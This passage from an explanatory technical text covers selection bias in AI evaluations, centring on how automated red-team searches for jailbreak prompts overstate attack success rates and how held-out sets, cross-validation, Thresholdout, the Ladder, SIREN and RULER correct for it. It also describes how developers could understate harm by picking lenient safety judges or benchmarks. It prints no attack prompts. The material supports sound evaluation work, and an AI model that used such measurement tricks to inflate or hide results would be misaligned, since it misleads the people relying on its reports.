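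The final scoring needs fresh responses even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next word. Outputs can still vary, for instance because of how the provider groups incoming requests for processing. If the claim allows 50 attempts per request, each request set aside for the report needs 50 new attempts, and the scoring must use the same method to recognise a success.

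New requests and new responses don't remove consistent judge errors. A second judge can catch some of them, but a person should check at least a sample. Suppose the judge marks 80 of 200 responses as successes. A person reads all 80 and confirms 60, then reads 40 randomly chosen responses from the 120 marked as failures and finds two real successes, which suggests about six among all 120. The corrected rate is (60 + 6)/200, or 33%, instead of 40%. The margin of error should be a little wider, because the six is an estimate from a small sample. Where possible, the person should not know which prompt produced a response. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions about such blinding and about the role of each part of the data.

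A server may crash during the final scoring, or a program may cut off the end of a request. The tester should decide beforehand which faults justify another run and then rerun every affected response, including those that looked like successes, because rerunning only the failures would raise the score. If the tester changes the prompt because it performed badly, the changed prompt needs a new report set.

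In any one search, the difference between the search score and the held-out score is a noisy measure of selection bias. With 300 search requests, 200 held-out requests and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. If the winning prompt falls from 52% to 48%, luck might have raised its search score by considerably more than 4 points, or not at all. The 48% is still an unbiased estimate of the prompt's true rate.

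### One split, repeated splits or nested cross-validation

A single split estimates the success rate of the specific prompt the search found, which is usually what someone who might use or defend against that prompt wants to know. But another random split could have produced a different winner, and one run can't show how much the winners would vary between splits.

With repeated splits, the tester divides the groups again at random, reruns the search from the start and scores the new winner, perhaps ten times. The average score estimates how well the search does with a search set of that size. The splits share many requests, so the ten results aren't independent, and the tester can't treat ten scores on 200 requests as one score on 2,000. The tester must rerun the search for each split because the old winner was chosen using some of the requests in the new report set.

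Nested cross-validation works for a red-team search as it does for gene selection. The tester divides the requests into, for example, five parts, or folds, keeping related requests in the same fold. The tester then runs the complete search five times, each time leaving out a different fold and scoring the winner on it with fresh responses. Each request counts towards the average exactly once.

Each search has to start from the original prompts. If the second search starts from the first one's winner, that prompt has already been tuned on requests now set aside for scoring. Reusing mutation rules that the program learned during the first search causes the same problem, as does using an idea that a researcher had while watching it. Nesting is therefore rarely practical for human red-teamers, who can't forget what worked. They need a single split or a new team for each fold.

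As in the gene studies, the average describes the search procedure, not any one winner. Here it estimates how well prompts from this search do on new requests when the search has four-fifths of the data. If the five winners score 55%, 20%, 50%, 25% and 50% on equal-sized folds, the average is 40%, but none of the prompts scored close to that.

The table compares the costs, assuming 500 requests in total and a search that tries 1,000 prompts on every request in its search set, with one response per prompt and request.

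| Design | Searches | Responses | What the held-out score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 300/200 split | 1 | 300,200 | The success rate of the prompt found |
| Ten 300/200 splits | 10 | 3,002,000 | The average success rate of prompts found with 300 requests |
| Five nested folds | 5 | 2,000,500 | The average success rate of prompts found with 400 requests |

A final search on all 500 requests to find a prompt to keep would add another 500,000 responses to either of the last two designs. When a search needs many responses, a single split with a report set of a few hundred requests is usually better. Nesting makes more sense when requests are scarce and the claim is about the search method.

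Repeated splitting needs far fewer model calls if the tester fixed the whole pool of prompts in advance. After running every prompt on every request, the tester can choose the winner on one part of the stored results, score it on the other, and repeat this with thousands of different splits without querying the model again. This doesn't work for a genetic search, because it would have created different prompts if it had searched on different requests.

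### How a report set wears out

The first score on a report set is unbiased because nothing about the set has influenced the prompt. Suppose the tester sees 44%, changes the prompt and tries again, keeping the change if the score goes up. After fifty attempts, the tester has used the report set to choose among fifty prompts. If all fifty had a true rate of 40% and their scores were independent, the highest score on a set of 200 requests would be nearly 8 points too high on average.

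Test data can influence training without anyone meaning to cheat. Varma and Simon point out that the original article on the shrunken centroid classifier used both the cross-validated error and the test error to choose the classifier's main setting, which made the test data part of the training.

The bias can exceed the best-of-K figure when someone combines information from many scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed this in *The Ladder* for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit predicted labels and see their score on a public ranking. If an entrant submits 400 random lists of yes-or-no answers to a test with 4,000 hidden labels, the best list will score about 52%. If the entrant then takes a majority vote on each answer among the lists that scored above 50%, the combined list will score about 57%, although its true accuracy on other labels is still 50%. In this attack, the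 bias grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. When someone picks the best of k fixed lists, the bias grows only as √((log k)/n).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result from a more ordinary procedure. They created 10,000 training samples and 10,000 held-out samples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 that looked strongest in the training set. It scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. The held-out score was inflated, despite the set's size, because the same set had helped choose the features. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validating the feature check wouldn't have solved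 the problem, because the same data would still have been used both to choose the features and to test the final classifier.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to answer many questions from one held-out set while revealing very little about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For a prompt search, it would work like this:

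1. The tester submits a prompt.
2. The program compares the prompt's search score with its score on the report set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the search score. The tester learns only that it was about right.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the report-set score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
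5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Adding noise this way comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. Here the noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single item, so the tester can't gradually learn the set's quirks. In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the features a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst could still use Thresholdout to find a good classifier.

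Thresholdout needs far more data than most red-team collections contain. To have 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within 5 points of the truth, with a budget of ten overfitted answers, a tester would need about 55 million held-out items according to the formula in the proof. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their own experiment and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives explicit error bounds for Thresholdout, but with a 4-point threshold the 95% bound is at least 18 points in each direction.

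Small sets also use up the budget quickly. With 300 search requests and 200 report requests, a prompt with a true rate of 40% will have search and report scores that differ by more than the 4-point threshold about 37% of the time, even if it wasn't selected for its search score. A winner with an inflated search score will exceed the threshold more often.

#### The Ladder

In Blum and Hardt's method, the organiser reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. The organiser keeps the report set hidden and chooses a margin, say 3 points. If a new submission beats the best released score by more than the margin, the organiser releases its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the best released score again. This makes the voting attack much weaker, because the entrant no longer learns which unsuccessful submissions were slightly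 better than chance.

A second version automatically compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and sets the margin to the standard error of the difference. If two prompts give different results on 20% of 200 requests, the margin is about 3.2 points. Blum and Hardt say this rule is mainly a heuristic. It corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15 and does not adjust for the number of submissions.

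In their simulation with 4,000 labels, the score under the usual ranking system became increasingly inflated as submissions accumulated. Under the Ladder, the remaining error was no larger than expected from picking the best of the same number of random submissions. The Ladder therefore limits the extra bias from using earlier scores to adjust later submissions, but some of the ordinary bias from picking the best result can remain.

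The Ladder's guarantee also requires a large set. Suppose an organiser wants 95% confidence that the released score is within 10 points of the best true score among 100 submissions. With the most favourable margin, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 34,000 items. If all 100 submissions were fixed in advance, about 415 would be enough. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when several teams share the set, the number of items needed under the Ladder rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

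With a few hundred requests, it is simpler to count how often anyone scores a prompt on the report set and use the set for one final result. A tester who needs feedback during the search can set aside another part of the data for it. The competition site Kaggle does this by showing entrants their scores on a public part of the test data and ranking them at the end on a private part.

### Why reuse often did little harm

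Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and when others checked the results, the damage was often small. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* found that classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on 10,000 new photographs. As in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, the newer models kept their lead. AlexNet, one of the oldest neural networks in the study, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell by less, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Accuracy returned almost to its old level when the researchers built a test set from only the easiest of the new photographs, so the drop was probably due to harder photographs rather than overfitting.

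In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). This is a cleaner test because the data for the two scores usually came from a random split of the same dataset. They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The public and private scores agreed closely overall in all but one, and the organisers of that competition confirmed that its split was not properly random. In two of the four largest competitions, the top tenth of submissions showed little difference between the scores. In the other two, the scores of the top tenth differed by about 1 point, and in one of those the private score was higher. Some differences were still larger than chance would explain, so reuse may have had an effect, but usually a small one.

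The size of the test sets explains much of this. One competition had 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 items. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the best-of-K formula gives a bias of only about 0.4 points. Choosing the best of ten prompts on a 200-item test set can produce more than ten times that bias.

A test set also lasts longer when the models tested on it are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers succeed and fail on many of the same pictures. In the best-of-K formula, a correlation of 0.75 between scores halves the bias. The study also reports that higher accuracy makes overfitting harder. Blum and Hardt suggest that test sets last longer partly because researchers who use them only to check for a clear improvement over their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

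Red-teamers can't count on the same protection. Their prompts may be similar too, but collections of harmful requests often contain only a few hundred items, and an automated search can respond to every small difference in score. The competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers look more like red-teaming. One had a public test set of 90 items. Another had about 4,000 items in total, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the number of independent items was much smaller.

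## Choosing prompts and scaffolds for a benchmark

Tuning a prompt or scaffold on a benchmark is a form of wrapper selection, and its bias depends largely on the number of tasks. If ten equally good prompts each answer 25% of 1,251 questions correctly and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best-of-K formula gives a bias of 1.3 points. Scaffolds take longer to run, so teams often test them on fewer tasks. With ten scaffolds that each solve 40% of 50 tasks, the same correlation gives a bias of 7.5 points.

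### Estimating how well a tuning procedure works

A company that retunes its prompts every time it changes models may care less about one prompt than about how well its tuning usually works. Zhang and colleagues therefore take as their target quantity the performance on fresh data of a whole procedure, which is to tune within a fixed budget and then deploy the result. Their method, SIREN, works from a single finished search:

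1. Run the search on one set of tasks and freeze a shortlist of the configurations it returns.
2. Run every configuration on the shortlist on a separate pool of tasks.
3. Split this pool at random into two parts.
4. Use the scores on the first part to give each configuration a weight, with larger weights for higher scores.
5. Multiply each configuration's score on the second part by its weight, and add up the results.
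6. Repeat the split several times and average the totals.
7. Bootstrap over the tasks to get a confidence interval.

Each split uses different tasks to set the weights and to score the configurations, so luck on the weight-setting tasks doesn't inflate the total.

If a configuration scores s on the first part, as a fraction between 0 and 1, its weight is

exp(s/τ) / (sum of exp(s/τ) over the whole shortlist).

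The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top scorer. A very small τ gives the top scorer nearly all the weight, as in ordinary selection, while a large τ gives all the configurations similar weights.

SIREN uses weights because picking a single winner makes confidence intervals unreliable when two configurations are nearly tied. Swapping a few tasks can then change the winner, and the bootstrap does not capture this variation. In simulations with two close candidates, 95% intervals based on picking the winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

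The bootstrap gives each task one random multiplier and recalculates the estimate from the tasks' separate contributions. The main experiments repeat this 2,000 times. A task can contribute to the score in one split and to the weights in another, and using the same multiplier for both keeps those effects linked. This gives almost the same intervals as resampling the tasks and repeating all the splits, but in one test it was about 38 times faster.

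Other simulations measured the bias that SIREN is meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues gave every candidate the same true accuracy of about 60% and scored them on 500 tasks. The best score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with fifty. The candidates' scores had a correlation of about 0.23 because the same tasks tended to be easy or hard for all of them. With that correlation, the best-of-K formula predicts biases of 1.6, 3.0 and 4.3 points. SIREN's error was never more than 0.3 points.

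This bias can decide a comparison between two teams. When one team tried fifty candidates and the other tried three, the first team's best score was higher in 94% of simulations, even though all the candidates were equally good. In a similar simulation with fifty candidates, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high.

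### The MMLU-Pro experiments

Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used random search and DSPy, which has the model write candidate instructions and then looks for the best combination of instructions and worked examples. They ran each tuner at four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens (words or word fragments), for a total of 44 cases per subject and tuner.

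The tuners worked on 100 questions and returned a shortlist of ten configurations for random search or six for DSPy. The separate pool held 1,251 mathematics questions or 1,101 law questions. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of turning the results from this pool into one number:

- the highest score on the whole pool
- one split, which picks the winner on one half and scores it on the other
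- the average of ten such splits
- SIREN, with ten splits and τ = 1.

The table shows how far each number was from a common reference value, on average over the 44 cases.

| Subject and tuner | Highest score | One split | Ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
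| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

They also checked how often each method correctly identified whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, using the same reference. In the order of the table, the highest score was correct in 21, 33, 15 and 40 of the 44 cases, and SIREN was correct in 42, 43, 42 and 40.

The reference isn't the true accuracy of the winning prompt, so the errors don't show that selection bias made the highest score wrong in nearly two-thirds of the law cases with random search.

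#### What the reference measures

The reference is SIREN's estimate from 100,000 splits of the same table of results. SIREN's tiny errors therefore show mainly that ten splits give nearly the same answer as 100,000. They don't measure how close SIREN's estimate is to performance on new questions, because both numbers depend on the same questions. The simulations with known true values are better evidence that SIREN works.

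The weights are a bigger problem. If one prompt on a shortlist of ten scores 35% and the other nine score 25%, τ = 1 gives the best prompt a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. The weighted accuracy is 26.1%, almost the same as the plain average of 26.0% and about 9 points below the best prompt. Even with τ = 0.1, the value used in the simulations, the best prompt would get only 23% of the weight. The reference in the MMLU-Pro experiments is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, which is roughly what a team would get by deploying a prompt from the shortlist at random.

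Selection bias alone can't explain some of the gaps. With random search on mathematics and the smallest budget, the highest score was 5.2 points above the reference. Even if all ten prompts had been equally good and their scores independent, the best-of-K formula would give a bias of only about 1.9 points. The gap also fell to 2.1 points with the largest budget, although the shortlist always had ten prompts. A likely reason is that a short search leaves more weak prompts on the shortlist, which lowers the average score but hardly affects the highest.

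For Qwen2.5-7B with the smallest budget, the highest score was 32.4% and the reference was 21.3%. When Zhang and colleagues picked the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, the average score over ten splits was 32.3%. The winner did almost as well on questions that weren't used to choose it, so nearly all of the 11-point gap comes from comparing the best prompt with an average one.

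The ten-split scores also help separate the two effects in the full results, because a single winner is still picked but is scored on held-out questions. The highest score was 0.7 to 0.9 points above the ten-split score for every subject and tuner. This difference slightly overstates the selection bias, since a winner picked on half the questions tends to be a little worse than one picked on all of them. Selection bias therefore accounts for at most about 0.8 of the 3.06 points for mathematics with random search. By the same reasoning, it accounts for nearly all of the 1.01 points for law with DSPy.

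The choice of reference also affects the verdicts. With the smallest budget on mathematics, the default prompt for Phi-3.5 scored 19.2%. The highest score after random search was 23.4%, and the ten-split score was 23.5%, so a team that deployed the winner could expect to gain about 4 points over the default. But the study used a reference of 17.5%, so it marked the verdict "tuning helped" as wrong.

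#### Errors against matched targets

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with a target that follows its own rule for choosing a configuration.

| Method | Average error | Average size of error | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | +0.22 points | 0.22 points | 165 of 176 |
| One split | −0.66 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| Ten splits | −0.44 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | −0.05 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

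The highest score was right in only 109 of the 176 cases when measured against the common reference, but in 165 when measured against its own target, the same number as SIREN. Most of its apparent mistakes therefore came from the change of target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to the common reference differs from accuracy for a method's own target.

The appendix doesn't establish how large the selection bias was, though. It treats the observed table as the whole population of questions, so it takes a prompt's score on the 1,251 mathematics questions as its true accuracy. If the winning prompt was lucky on those questions, that supposed true accuracy is inflated by the same luck. The +0.22 measures only how much worse the choice of winner would be if the questions were redrawn from the table.

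The same assumption makes the split methods look worse than they are. If a prompt's total score over the table is fixed and the prompt does unusually well on one half, it must do worse on the other. Its held-out score therefore tends to fall below its score on the whole table, even though the held-out score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new questions. This probably explains much of the −0.44 for ten splits.

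A score from a single split is noisy. With about 625 questions in the scoring half and an accuracy of 25%, the margin of error is 3.4 points, which is often more than the difference between the tuned and default prompts. The problem was worse in a code-writing experiment with only 64 tasks in total. With the smaller budget, the average of the single-split scores was only 0.12 points from the reference, but a typical score missed it by 4.25 points. Averaging over ten splits reduced the typical miss to 1.91 points.

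Zhang and colleagues also repeated the whole search inside a nested cross-validation for one model, Qwen3-8B, on law. The winning prompts averaged 32.4% on the outer test questions, and SIREN's estimate was 32.7%. SIREN's weighted rule did only 0.35 points worse than picking the winner. But in the main law experiment, which used the same model, type of tuner and budget, the reference was about 4 points below the ten-split score. The repeated search drew its candidates from a fixed library, so the difference between the two rules seems to depend heavily on which prompts reach the shortlist.

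A team that will deploy one frozen prompt can therefore skip SIREN and score that prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it. SIREN is more useful for comparing tuning methods or budgets, provided the team sets τ to match how it will choose a prompt. SIREN's interval doesn't cover variation between searches, because it treats the shortlist as fixed.

The experiments also involved a fairly mild form of reuse. The tuners never used the main pool, so only the final choice among six or ten configurations depended on it. If a team runs its whole search on the benchmark and reports the top score, that score could have a much larger bias.

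Estimating prompt scores from fewer runs doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tried PromptEval, which runs only some of the prompt-question pairs and estimates the rest with a statistical model. On mathematics with DSPy, its estimate for the best prompt was more than 8 points below the reference when it ran 5% of the pairs, because the model pulled the estimated scores of strong prompts towards the average. When it ran every pair, its estimate was just the highest observed score.

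### Testing many variants and publishing one

Companies can also search over whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the one they released. The paper's count for January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, was 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Each variant is one configuration and each vote is an item, so the best-of-K bias applies even if every vote is honest.

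To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to ordinary noise because the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. That is correct, but the same noise creates selection bias. The intervals extended about 21 points on each side of the scores, which implies a standard error of about 11. On average, the higher of two such scores will be about 6 points above the true value, and the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points above it.

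The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and the spread determines the result. Part of the simulated gain also comes from finding a variant that really is better. LMArena estimates that pre-release testing raises a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

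New votes reduce the bias because they were not used to choose the variant. If the published score combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, a bias of 11 points falls to about 7, and with 27,000 new votes it falls to about 1. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of having more variants to choose from. LMArena argues that this advantage is a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use. But a ranking of companies is misleading if one has tried 27 variants and another only one, as in the earlier example of methods compared by their best seed.

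The two sides also dispute whether access was equal. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a competitor on the site, say that only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Neither side has published the scores of Meta's 27 variants, which are needed to measure how much Meta gained from choosing among them.

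Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants each company can have at a time, for example to three. The highest score would still be biased, but readers could see how many variants it was picked from and how much lower the others scored.

### Choosing the settings that show least harm

A developer usually wants a low score on a safety benchmark. If it tries several settings and reports the one with the least harm, selection makes the reported harm rate too low. Suppose a developer tests 20 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) on 200 harmful requests, and the model's true rate of harmful answers is 5% with each prompt. If the results are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 2.4%, half the true rate. The developer can correct this by scoring the chosen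 system prompt on new requests.

New requests won't help if the developer has chosen a lenient judge. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under each version, the judge assessed the same set of answers from six models to 400 harmful requests.

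For DeepSeek V3, the harmful rate was 13.3% with the most lenient instructions and 37.5% with the strictest. The average over the 12 versions was 26.2%, so a developer who picked the most lenient version could report about half the average rate. Sampling luck explains little of this difference. If 12 equally strict judges made independent errors on 400 requests, the lowest rate would be only about 3.6 points below the average, but here it was 13 points below. Most of the difference would reappear on new requests because the lenient instructions apply a lower standard, so a developer who chooses them changes the target quantity.

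Rewording the judge's instructions mattered more than the deliberate differences between them, such as whether the judge had to assess each claim in an answer separately. Three versions with the same structure and kind of opening could give rates up to 20 points apart.

A developer can use this freedom to change a ranking. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Kimi K2.5 under all 12 versions. But using the most lenient version for GLM-5 and the strictest for Kimi K2.5 gives rates of 7.9% and 17.7%, which makes GLM-5 look much safer. The choice of version hardly mattered for GPT-4.1, whose rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

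Most of the variation came from the 100 requests about copyrighted text, for which the harmful rate changed by 39.6 points between versions. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points. Xinran Zhang had no human labels to compare with the judge's verdicts, so the study can't show which version was most accurate.

Choosing among published benchmarks gives a developer even more freedom. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took the questions and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks and tried every combination on 13 open models. One benchmark's scoring method rated 97% of the answers to its own questions unsafe, because it counted almost any answer as a failure. The other four methods rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe.

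Changing the scoring method tended to change a model's unsafe rate more than changing the questions did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because they tested only 13 models. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under most combinations of questions and scoring method. Models in the middle moved much more, and the rank of one model fine-tuned for finance varied by nine places. Developers of mid-ranked models therefore have the most to gain from choosing a benchmark after seeing the results.

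Neither study looked for developers who had done this, so the figures show only how much such a choice could change the results. An evaluator can prevent it by fixing the requests, the judge and the judge's exact instructions before anyone sees a score, and using them for every model. The harm rates will still depend on how strict the judge is, but no developer will have chosen the judge to suit its own model.

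## Correcting a score when no data were set aside

When a search has already used every item to choose the winner, statistical corrections can estimate how much of the winning score was luck. They work reasonably well if the list of configurations was fixed before scoring began, and much less well after a genetic search.

### What the log must contain

Most corrections need the result of every configuration on every item. For 200 prompts tested on 100 requests, that is a table of 20,000 entries, mostly zeros and ones. The top-scoring prompt's own results show how noisy its score is, but not how many other prompts were tried or how close their scores were. A list of total scores includes the other prompts, but it doesn't show how strongly the scores are correlated, because that depends on whether the prompts succeeded on the same requests.

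The correction needs a log of every prompt tested, including those the search discarded. Suppose all 200 prompts have a true rate of 20%, the winner scores 31%, and the tester keeps only the ten best. The bias is 11 points, but a correction that uses only those ten will adjust for a search of ten prompts and subtract at most about 7. This mistake is easy to make with genetic searches, because the program needs only the surviving prompts to continue and may overwrite the rest.

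When a log records only accepted changes, harmful changes can appear as gains. Suppose every mutation really lowers a prompt's success rate by 4 points, the measured change has a standard error of 4 points, and the program accepts a mutation only if the measured score goes up. About 16% of the mutations will be accepted. By Hu and Tang's calculation, the measured change for these is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, or 6.1 points. The average change in the log will therefore be a gain of about 2 points, although each mutation lowers the true success rate by 4 points.

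### RULER

RULER, the method that Xu and colleagues developed for public rankings of language models, repeats the contest on random selections of the same tasks and measures how lucky the winners are. For a benchmark with N tasks, it works like this:

1. Choose a number of tasks m that is smaller than N. The default is N^0.9, rounded down.
2. Draw m tasks at random, allowing repeats. Keep all the models' results on each drawn task together, which preserves the correlation between their scores.
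3. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
4. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on m tasks are noisier than scores on N.
7. Subtract the result from the published top score.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, had 173 entries when Xu and colleagues analysed it. With m = 268, the average difference was about 1.5 points. Multiplying this by √(268/500) = 0.73 gives an adjustment of 1.1 points for first place. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%, so Xu and colleagues averaged the adjustments for first and second place. The average, 0.9 points, lowers both scores to 78.3%.

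Drawing all 500 tasks each time would correct too little. The observed winner's lead may be luck, but resampling tends to preserve that lead, so the same model wins too often. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so a small lead has less effect on which model wins. Xu and colleagues checked this in simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores. The top score was 1.41 points too high without a correction, 0.46 with full-size resamples and 0.21 with RULER. The root-mean-square error, which measures how far a typical score was from the truth, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because a correction for average luck can't remove ordinary sampling error.

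#### Results on 14 benchmarks

The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks. It was more than 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. Adjustments of this size matter because new entries often take the lead by a small margin. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

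The resamples also show how uncertain the ranking is. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of resamples. RULER puts entries in the same tier if their plausible ranks overlap, and the top tier had 13 entries.

To test the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half 200 times. They ranked the models and applied RULER on one half, then scored the winner on the other. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction was less accurate on some individual benchmarks. On LiveBench instruction following, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high and RULER removed only 4.6. On a benchmark of airline customer service, the score was 4.4 points too high and RULER removed 5.9. In both cases, each half had only 25 tasks.

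RULER's estimates can also help in planning a benchmark. If the leading models are about equally good, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to 1 point and about 2,500 to reduce it to half a point.

#### Using it on a prompt search

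The best choice of m depends on how much the configurations differ. In simulations with 100 equally good models, the default m gave an error about 50% larger than the best m, which was close to √N. When the models differed widely, such small resamples obscured the real differences, and the default did better. Many prompts in a search may be nearly equal, so a tester should compare the range of their scores with the standard error. The scores of 200 equally good, independent prompts would typically span about 5.5 standard errors, or 22 points if the standard error is 4. If the observed range is no wider than that, a smaller m is better.

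RULER allows any correlation between configurations, but it assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population, which may not hold when tasks are related. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between tasks about the same type of problem, the adjustment on a telephone support benchmark rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Because there were only three types, the larger figure is better treated as a warning that related tasks can matter than as an estimate of how much.

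RULER also assumes a fixed list of configurations, but a genetic search would have written different prompts if it had been run on different requests. RULER can only rerank the prompts the search did write, so it doesn't account for the role of chance in what the search wrote.

### Bootstrapping a cross-validated winner

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, correct the score of a winner chosen by cross-validation without training any more models. Bootstrapping means drawing repeatedly from the data already collected, as RULER also does. Their version scores each winner on items that were left out of the draw:

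1. Cross-validate every configuration, and save its prediction for each sample from the round in which that sample was in the test part.
2. Draw as many samples as the dataset contains, allowing repeats. About 63% of the samples will appear at least once.
3. Find the configuration with the best saved predictions on the drawn samples.
4. Score that configuration on the 37% of samples that the draw missed.
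5. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores.

The analyst still uses the original winner but reports this average instead of its cross-validated score. The middle 95% of the repeated scores serves as a confidence interval.

The bootstrap's main advantage over nested cross-validation is that it needs far fewer training runs. With ten folds and 610 configurations, ordinary cross-validation followed by training the winning configuration takes 6,101 runs, and the bootstrap adds only arithmetic to that. Nested cross-validation takes 61,011 runs.

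An earlier version of the paper, by Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), compared the methods in simulations with 20 to 1,000 samples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased, and the bootstrap estimate was lower than the nested one by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points with 20 samples. This is probably because each bootstrap draw contains only 63% of the samples, so selecting on it yields a slightly worse configuration than selecting on the full data would.

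The same simulations show that a cruder correction can greatly overestimate the error. Tibshirani and Tibshirani's method takes the configuration with the lowest overall error, compares its error in each fold with the lowest error any configuration had in that fold, and adds the average difference to its overall error. If each fold holds one sample, some configuration will probably get it right by chance, making the lowest error in that fold zero. When this happens in every fold, the correction doubles the selected configuration's error rate, for example from 70% to 140%.

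Prompts need no training, so the table of results can replace the saved predictions. Drawing 100 times with replacement from 100 requests yields about 63 different ones, and the prompt that does best on those is scored on the other 37 or so. SIREN, described earlier, also chooses and scores on different parts of a pool, but the search has never used that pool.

*Just Add Data*, a paper about an automated modelling program that uses this bootstrap, compares it to adjusting p-values for testing many hypotheses. The paper limits the correction to new data with the same distribution as the old. The samples left out of a draw must also not have influenced the configurations. If a researcher picks genes using all the samples and then cross-validates, as in the studies that Ambroise and McLachlan criticised, the saved predictions are already biased and the bootstrap can't correct them. A genetic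 search for prompts fails the same condition, because the requests left out of a draw have already helped decide which prompts survived.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

An unusually high score is more likely than an ordinary one to have had help from luck. Shrinkage therefore moves each score part of the way towards the average of all the configurations:

corrected score = pool mean + [S²/(S² + E²)] × (observed score − pool mean),

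where S is the standard deviation of the true rates and E is the standard error of one score. The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences.

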